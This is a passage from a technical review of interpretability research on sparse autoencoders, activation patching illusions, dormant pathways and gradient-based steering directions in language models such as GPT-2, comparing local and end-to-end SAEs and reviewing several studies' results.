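Directions containing $-x$ changed the output more than directions without that term, and the new baseline changed the output more than uniformly random directions did. Differences between two real activations had almost the same effect as differences between two random ones. Subtracting $x$ therefore probably caused the greater sensitivity towards real activations that Heimersheim and Mendel had seen.

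The new baseline also mostly explained why some researchers had called SAE errors pathological. An SAE's reconstruction changes GPT-2's prediction much more than a uniformly random vector at the same distance from the original activation does. With the covariance-matched baseline, this difference nearly disappeared at layer 6, though it varied between layers. The errors of a local SAE seem to change the prediction about as much as ordinary variation of the same size.

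Lee and Heimersheim tested the latents themselves by adding the dictionary directions of latents that were inactive in the current text but active in other text. All three kinds of SAE had latents with larger effects than uniformly random directions. Whether these effects also exceeded the new baseline depended on the kind of SAE and on L0. Latents in sparser SAEs had larger effects.

The next comparison used three SAEs with an L0 near 30: the local SAE (30.9), the output-only SAE (27.5) and the SAE with the downstream term (31.4). Perturbing activations along the output-only latents changed the model's output least. For small perturbations, latents trained with the downstream term changed it less than local latents did, but the difference shrank as the perturbations grew.

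This result is surprising because one would expect end-to-end training to find the directions that affect the output most. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that end-to-end latents have less effect because they spread more evenly over all directions and so resemble uniformly random vectors more closely. This explanation fits Braun and colleagues' finding that output-only latents are the least crowded together, but it is less clear how far the explanation applies to SAEs trained with the downstream term.

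Lee and Heimersheim also warn that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may be unfair, because end-to-end SAEs explain more of the model's performance at the same L0. Matching by loss increase instead would pair the output-only SAE with a local SAE that has an L0 of about 69. Since latents from denser SAEs had smaller effects, this comparison would be more favorable to end-to-end training and might reverse the result.

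The experiment also measures only one part of functional importance. It adds every latent at the same length, whatever its usual strength, to text where it would normally be inactive. A latent that matters a lot in its own context might have little effect elsewhere. Even so, if end-to-end training mostly found directions with little variance and a large effect per unit of length, this test should have detected them, and on average it did not.

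Lengthening the reconstruction errors gave different results. For local SAEs, the divergence stayed close to the covariance-matched baseline at every length. For both end-to-end SAEs, it stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. The low divergence at short lengths is expected, since training ensures that the actual error has little effect on the output. The rise might be due to shrinkage, where the reconstruction is much shorter than the activation. The error then points largely back towards zero, so lengthening it shortens the activation. Layer normalisation cancels the shortening at first, but a vector that goes past zero comes out reversed.

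### Dormant pathways

A direction can change the output strongly, and in just the expected way, without being one that the model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens in activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one input into another. To patch along a direction $v$ of length one, a researcher replaces the activation $h_B$ on input B by

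$$h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v,$$

which gives it input A's coordinate along $v$. If the model then behaves as it does on A, it is tempting to conclude that $v$ carries the difference between the two inputs.

Suppose the activation is (1, 0) on A and (−1, 0) on B, and the next layer reads only the second coordinate. The first coordinate distinguishes the inputs but is disconnected from the output. The second affects the output but is dormant, because it is zero on both inputs. Patching along either coordinate changes nothing. Now patch along $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. The coordinates of A and B along $v$ are $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$, so the patched activation is

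$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt2\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (0, 1).$$

The output changes from 0 to 1, even though it is 0 on both original inputs. The inputs differ in the disconnected coordinate, and copying along this direction turns that difference into a change in the dormant coordinate, which affects the output. Copying the whole activation from A gives (1, 0) and an output of 0, which shows that the change came from copying only part of the activation.

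Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The model has to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. They looked for information about which name comes first using distributed alignment search, which finds a direction by gradient descent on its patching effect. They ran the search in the hidden layer of an MLP and in the residual stream, and measured how much patching reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where a reduction above 100% means the preference reverses.

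| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the effect in the MLP comes from a part of the direction that cannot itself affect the output. Such parts exist because the MLP maps 3,072 hidden numbers to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on the output. The measured effects come from a test on new names, objects and sentence patterns, so such testing did not expose the problem. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so the effect doesn't require anything the MLP has learned.

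They acknowledge that the MLP might instead contain two meaningful directions whose effects normally cancel. They think this is unlikely because their argument predicts a misleading direction in almost every MLP that lies between two communicating parts of a model, and it would be surprising if all of these MLPs held real signals that happened to cancel.

### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next weights ignore, so a good direction can also have a large disconnected part.

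Their example is a small network that Makelov and colleagues had used. On input $x$, its hidden activation is $(x, 0, x)$ and its output is $2h_2 + h_3 = x$. Makelov and colleagues treat $h_3$ as the real direction and $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ as the misleading one. Patching along either from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5. But the $h_3$ direction fails the test that was meant to detect misleading directions. Removing its disconnected part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with this vector gives an output of only 1.8, a change 20% as large as the original.

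This figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. When rescaled to length one, (0, 0.4, 0.2) gives the full output of 5, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase the loss of effect. The remainder of the misleading direction rescales to the same vector, because a network with one output responds to only one direction. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the good one. So neither version of the test can separate the two directions in this network. The test is less limited in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

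Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that a patch can remove half of a very slight preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single part of the model that shifts the preference by half is significant, because several parts often contribute to one signal. Wu and colleagues also expect overfitting in a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, because Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts.

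Requiring high accuracy would have prevented the mistake of reporting the MLP direction as a discovery. But the low accuracy doesn't explain why the search also works on random weights. The two groups agree on much of the mathematics and agree that the direction in the residual stream is a success.

In the same small network, an output-only SAE could use a dormant pathway. It could replace $(x, 0, x)$ with $(0, 0.4x, 0.2x)$, which gives the same output. The penalty on strengths favours this replacement because it is the shortest vector that gives that output. But 80% of the output would then come through $h_2$, which is always zero in the original network. Neither the loss nor the KL divergence would reveal the change.

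Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers contribute at that position has to pass through it. Braun and colleagues' SAEs already operate on the residual stream, which should help, but this does not rule out their original worry that latents might use the later layers in an unusual way.

### Detecting a hidden pathway

The distance between an intervention's activations and natural ones does not by itself show whether the intervention's result is misleading. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching, optimised directions and SAE reconstructions all produce activations outside the natural distribution. This may be harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if the difference activates a hidden pathway.

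*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether interventions work through a model's normal pathways by planting hidden ones in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The planted pathways were inactive on every prompt in the benchmark, so switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of the successes of directions optimised in the altered models came mainly through the planted pathways, provided that these pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. On subject–verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Gradient descent will evidently find directions that act through a hidden pathway if that is easier than using the normal one.

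Two common measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying the misleading successes on the pronoun task. A causal test did better, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 for the same kinds of pathway. Liu and Chen held each later MLP neuron within the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range, which is consistent with Wu and colleagues' doubts about the evidence for such pathways in real models. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement appeared to rely on unusual later activity when Liu and Chen excluded the top principal component and the direction that an ordinary search had found. They call these candidates because nobody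 knows the true mechanism. However, the test caught at most 2.6% of misleading successes when each neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unnatural.

Preventing the problem during training may be easier than detecting it afterwards. On GPT-2, Liu and Chen added a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers, similar to Braun and colleagues' downstream term. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that came mainly from planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not help when they barred the search from the directions the model normally uses. The search then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes with these pathways were still misleading.

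## Which units differ from those that activation statistics find

If later computation is a better guide than activation statistics, methods that use it should find units that PCA and local SAEs miss. PCA or a local SAE can miss a unit in three ways. The unit may be absent, so that the basis or dictionary can't reproduce it. It may be spread over several directions, none of which represents it alone. Or one direction may match it well but be hard to pick out among many others that have no effect.

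### Absent, spread out or buried

For a known unit, one experiment can separate these cases. We change the unit's value in the activation, hold everything else fixed, and check how the representation in the basis or dictionary changes. If the reconstruction doesn't preserve the unit's effect on the output, the unit is absent. If preserving the effect requires several latents or components to change together, the unit is spread out. If a single latent is enough, the unit is present, but it is buried if the usual ranking, by variance or activation strength for example, places it below units that we could remove without affecting the output.

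PCA misses units only when someone discards its low-variance components, whereas a dictionary can miss a unit that is left in its reconstruction error. Comparing PCA with the local interaction basis in small models gave examples of the other two problems. The local interaction basis found one animal-or-vehicle direction where PCA had several, and it left out most of the PCA units that the next layer ignores.

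Finding an absent unit requires a new dictionary, and finding a spread-out unit requires a different choice of directions. Finding a buried unit takes less work, because it only requires re-ranking the units in an existing dictionary.

### The latents that differ in GPT-2 small

Braun and colleagues compared the latents of local SAEs with those of end-to-end SAEs trained with the downstream term, choosing pairs with similar loss increases. They plotted both sets of dictionary directions on one map using UMAP, which places similar vectors near each other in two dimensions. Then they inspected areas where the two SAEs seemed to differ.

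The clearest difference was at layer 10, where one area contained 593 local latents and only 2 end-to-end ones. The latents there had no obvious common subject, but they pointed away from the first principal component, which is almost exactly the direction of the very large activations at the first position of each text. The end-to-end SAE reconstructed this component well at that position (the correlation between original and reconstructed values was 0.996) but badly at all later positions (0.262).

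To test whether the poor reconstruction mattered, Braun and colleagues replaced the component's value at every later position with a value from a later position in another text. The resulting KL divergence was only 0.01, smaller than for any of the other first 30 components. The model evidently makes little use of the component's exact value at these positions, but the local SAE still reproduces it accurately.

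This is good evidence that squared error can make an SAE represent something of little consequence. It is weaker evidence that a component can have high variance without having an effect, because much of this component's variance presumably comes from the first position, which the test did not change. The test also replaced the component rather than the 593 latents. Each latent points only partly away from the component, and the rest of its direction may do something useful. The 593 latents make up about 2% of the 33,000 that the local SAE uses at this layer, so they explain only a small part of the difference between the two dictionaries.

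At layer 6, Braun and colleagues described seven areas:

| What the latents respond to or promote | Local | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly late positions in the text | 91 | 18 |
| Mostly end-of-text markers, some line breaks | 2 | 48 |
| "By" and "from" | 31 | 20 |
| "At" | 19 | 11 |
| Words that open a new sentence, such as "However" | 67 | 3 |
| Much the same as the previous row | 8 | 19 |
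| Particular words and phrases | 71 | 41 |

The local latents for "by" distinguish many contexts, including "led by", "killed by" and "step-by-step", while the end-to-end latents respond to the word in a broad range of contexts. This looks like feature splitting. But the local SAE has 26,000 latents in use and the end-to-end SAE 15,000, a ratio of 1.7, and the ratios for "by", "at" and the particular words are all between 1.5 and 1.8. The local SAE therefore doesn't split these words more than one would expect from its size. (Its size may itself be a result of splitting.)

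The latents for sentence openings differ more, even after adding the two similar rows together. However, some of the local SAE's distinctions here do seem relevant to predicting the next word. One local latent is active on full stops in technical writing and promotes words like "Additionally", and another is active on full stops in baking recipes and promotes words like "Then".

The end-of-text area is the only one where the end-to-end SAE has a large surplus of latents that isn't offset by a neighbouring area. Most of the 48 latents respond to the same marker, so they look more like one feature split many times than 48 separate features. The downstream term may cause this, because squared error at later layers gives large activations a lot of weight, and end-of-text markers have unusually large values along the first principal component at layer 10. If so, the surplus comes from the preference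 for variance that end-to-end training was meant to avoid.

The seven areas together contain about 1% of each dictionary, and Braun and colleagues picked them by eye from a map that necessarily distorts distances. They are useful examples but a poor basis for estimating how much the dictionaries differ overall.

### New directions and new units

In a broader comparison, Braun and colleagues matched each end-to-end latent to the local latent with the most similar direction. With the downstream term, the similarities had two peaks, with one group of latents having close local counterparts and another pointing in quite different directions. Output-only latents were less similar to local ones on average, but this difference means less because they vary so much between seeds. The downstream term removes most of that variation, so the dissimilar group is less likely to be noise. The evidence would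 be stronger if those same latents were shown to recur across seeds.

These directions are new, but I would not yet call them units of computation that the local SAE lacks.

A direction with low similarity to every local latent has no close one-to-one match, but a few local latents may still combine to form it. For example, the sum of four perpendicular latents of equal strength has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with each of them. The second peak could therefore consist of units that the local SAE splits across several latents. To show that these units are missing from the local SAE, one would have to rebuild each new direction from a few local latents and find that the rebuilt version loses the original's effect on the output.

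Two earlier results are also reasons for caution. Lee and Heimersheim found that small steps along end-to-end latents had a weak effect, and Karvonen's rank-2 correction had a large benefit.

An SAE latent can point in nearly the same direction as a feature and still never be active when that feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network that squeezes 32 known features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Each of the 22 had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. Yet 2 of these latents in a well-trained SAE, and 17 in a poorly trained one, were never active when their feature was present.

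In the well-trained SAE, this happened because the toy network often stores two features in opposite directions along one line. Bal's matching ignores the sign, so one latent can match both features. But latent strengths are never negative, so the latent is active for only one of them. Subtracting the latent's direction still changes the other feature in the expected way. The dictionary therefore contains a direction for influencing that feature but no latent for detecting it. In a public SAE for GPT-2 small, Bal found matches for only 7 of 83 concepts, and 1 of the 7 matching latents was inactive for the concept it matched.

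### Functional units in ordinary dictionaries

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) examined the weights of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B instead of reading the texts that activate each latent. Like Olmo and colleagues, they used the unembedding matrix to see which tokens each dictionary direction promotes. A latent passed their test if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and embeddings, and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens.

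On average, 24.0% of latents in the smaller Gemma model and 25.6% in the larger one passed. The share was highest in the early and late layers. In Llama, it rose from almost zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. Since Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median of one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, these figures are more useful for comparing layers than for estimating how many latents have a clear meaning.

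Liu and Deng also looked for latents that affect the next attention layer. Each attention head compares a query from one position with keys from others to determine how much information to take from each. Some latents concentrate a position's attention on a few targets, and others make a position attract attention. Liu and Deng set such latents to zero on the text that activated them most, and compared the effect with that of removing another latent of the same length, active at the same position. The median effect on attention was 43 to 2,161 times as large for latents that concentrate attention, and 9 to 37 times as large for those that attract it. Removing latents that promote particular tokens changed the top token's logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, against 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison latents.

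So dictionaries trained to reconstruct activations already contain many latents with specific downstream effects, and researchers can find them by examining weights, without training anything new. The test is favourable to these latents, since it measures each one's effect on the same quantity Liu and Deng used to choose it. A latent that redirects one attention head may also hardly change the final prediction.

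Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, measured how much can be achieved by selecting differently from existing directions. They split the activations of seven language models into components with four standard methods, including one closely related to PCA. They then gave each component a weight between 0 and 1 and fitted the weights, with a penalty on their total, either to reconstruct the activation or to preserve the model's prediction.

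The median reconstruction mask kept 73.0% of the total weight, while the median prediction mask kept 6.6%. When the prediction masks were used to reconstruct the activations, the squared error was 96% of the variance, against 22% for the reconstruction masks. Yet the KL divergence with the prediction masks was only 2.0% of the model's original loss, compared with 0.9% for the reconstruction masks. At first sight, more than nine-tenths of the components seem unnecessary for the prediction.

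The gap is probably exaggerated. Bernas and colleagues applied the same penalty to two losses that measure different things, so the reconstruction masks might have been much smaller at the same KL divergence. They also kept only one position per text. If the other positions retained their original activations, attention could have restored some of what the mask removed.

Another result suggests that the important components don't rank very low by variance. Bernas and colleagues estimated each component's importance from the squared change in loss when its contribution was slightly rescaled. In every model, this estimate had a rank correlation of between 0.85 and 0.96 with the component's activation energy (its average squared size). For the same number of components, choosing those with the most energy captured slightly more of the total importance than the prediction masks did. The correlation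 is partly built into the estimate, because a larger contribution has a larger effect at the same gradient. But size is a legitimate part of functional importance, and for these components it seems to be the larger part.

The study covers eight checkpoints from each model's training. In the three Pythia models, masks fitted in the same way disturbed the prediction more at later checkpoints (rank correlations of 0.83 to 1.00). In EuroBERT-210M, they disturbed it less at later checkpoints (−0.79 to −0.62). The study doesn't estimate when any component first becomes sufficient. These comparisons also don't follow individual components through training, so they can't show whether a unit starts with low variance and gains an effect later.

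### Detecting a concept and changing it

Gradients can also select a direction for a concept chosen in advance. In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) compared gradients with activations for this purpose, on 15 tasks and ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. For example, to find a direction for gender, they took texts that continue with "she" or "he". One method averages the difference between the activations at the two words, and another averages the difference between the loss gradients for the two words, at the position that predicts them. Both give a direction to add to the activations.

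Detection measures how well the method distinguishes the concept from alternatives and neutral text. Intervention is the average change in the target's probability when the direction is added or subtracted, in percentage points, with a limit on the damage to general language modelling. These are some of the results for Qwen-3.5-2B, with a single SAE latent for comparison:

| Task | Activations: detection | Activations: intervention | Gradients: detection | Gradients: intervention | SAE latent: detection | SAE latent: intervention |
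|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 100.0 | 2.0 | 88.7 | 23.4 | 97.9 | 20.1 |
| Country | 100.0 | 8.0 | 82.0 | 17.4 | 80.4 | 5.0 |
| Language of the text | 98.3 | 0.3 | 59.8 | 0.7 | 98.2 | 0.2 |
| Looking up a value by its key | 99.8 | 12.1 | 97.5 | 32.3 | 100.0 | 0.8 |
| Choosing the name that appears once | 100.0 | 19.8 | 99.0 | 40.0 | 99.9 | 4.2 |

Over all models and tasks, interventions with activation gradients worked about twice as well as those with activation differences when Drechsel and Herbold chose the layer for each concept. Without this choice, the advantage largely disappeared. Activation differences did better in some cases, such as gender in Mistral-7B (37.6 against 25.4). Interventions with SAE latents were the weakest, averaging 5.0 points.

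The latent for looking up values detects the concept perfectly but barely changes the output. Perhaps the effective direction is spread over several latents. Drechsel and Herbold combined up to 128 latents, which changed both scores only modestly. But they ranked the latents by detection, so a latent that changes the output but detects the concept poorly may have been left out. When they instead chose latents by their activity just before the target word, the average intervention score rose to 7.5 points, with large gains on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. In those two models, at least, the usual selection had missed more effective latents.

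Part of the gradient's advantage comes from the set-up. The loss gradient is by definition the direction in which a small step changes the target's probability fastest, so it should do well on a test of that probability. The activation differences come from the position where the word has already appeared, whereas the intervention has to act before the word appears. The gradient methods score lower at detecting concepts, but they do this by comparing gradients with gradients, so the scores don't show how well the same direction would detect the concept in an activation.

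The two aims need not conflict. In the earlier example with the output $x_1+x_2$, the gradient direction (1, 1) both predicts the output perfectly and changes it most for a step of a given length. But the experiment shows that a direction can detect a concept well and still have little effect on the output. A standard classifier trained on activations scored 100.0 for detecting gender in Qwen-3.5-2B, but adding its direction changed the target's probability by only 0.9 points.

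Barez and colleagues report that PCA did worse than most other methods, including SAEs, in recent benchmarks of detection and steering, but that it can beat SAEs at locating where a model represents something.

### Tests with planted units

These methods would be easier to judge on a network where we knew that a particular low-variance direction had a large effect. The closest experiment for PCA is in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. The researchers trained a small network to give two answers from 32 binary inputs. The easy answer copies one input, and the hard answer is whether the sum of four others is odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy one accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer.

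With only the top two principal components, the network still gave the easy answer perfectly, but it needed at least four to give the hard answer better than chance. When the researchers moved activations along each feature's direction, they could reverse the hard answer on every input without affecting the easy one, and this took a smaller movement than reversing the easy answer. The hard feature is therefore a known unit with low variance and a large effect. PCA discards it if only the top components are kept, and otherwise places it among the later components. Training the network on more easy features moved the hard feature into even later components.

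A basis weighted by gradients would keep both features, although the paper doesn't test one. The two outputs are linear functions of the last hidden layer, so the sensitivity matrix has a rank of at most two, and two units are enough to preserve both answers exactly. But if the outputs vary equally, the two eigenvalues can be equal, and each unit may be a mixture of the two features. The hard feature would then be present but spread across both units. An earlier layer would be a harder test because the algebra doesn't guarantee success there.

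The paper doesn't train an SAE to check whether it would lose the hard feature too. The easy feature also doesn't always have more variance. In one set of image experiments, shape had more variance than colour in networks with residual connections, even though colour was easier to learn.

Outside neural networks, Otto and colleagues did test a gradient-weighted projection on a system with a planted variable of this kind. Without outside input, its three variables follow

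$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + 20x_1x_3,\qquad \dot x_2 = -2x_2 + 20x_2x_3,\qquad \dot x_3 = -5x_3,$$

and the output is their sum. The third variable varies little compared with the others and soon dies away, but it makes them grow while it lasts. If all three start at 0.5, solving the equations shows that $x_3$ eventually multiplies $x_1$ by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If they start at 1, the factor is $e^4$, or about 55. A model that ignores $x_3$ misses this growth entirely.

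Otto and colleagues used two simulated runs to reduce the system to two dimensions, then predicted 100 new runs with random starting values. Their projection was about as accurate as one optimised directly for prediction by gradient descent. This confirms that weighting variance by sensitivity can recover a variable that varies little but has a large effect, in a system small enough for us to see why.

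Most tests of SAEs against known features use artificial activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built *SynthSAEBench*, a large benchmark of this kind. Its standard version has 16,384 known directions, some of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. They found that one type of SAE improved its reconstruction by exploiting the noise from overlapping features, without learning the features themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a simpler test, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, in which three types of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features.

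Artificial activations have no later layers, so none of the planted features has a downstream effect, and there is no output on which to train an end-to-end SAE. Bal's toy network has an output, but it represents its most important features well and drops the least important ones, so importance and variance don't conflict. The sparse language model of Korznikov and colleagues has both known units and later layers, but their comparison averages over all neurons and doesn't include an end-to-end SAE.

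Nobody seems to have published a test that trains local and end-to-end SAEs on the same network and checks which of them recovers a planted low-variance unit with a large effect. The network with an easy and a hard feature would be a natural place to start. The result would probably depend on the number of latents. A local SAE with enough latents should represent the hard feature to reduce the remaining error, so the informative test would use a dictionary too small to represent everything that varies.
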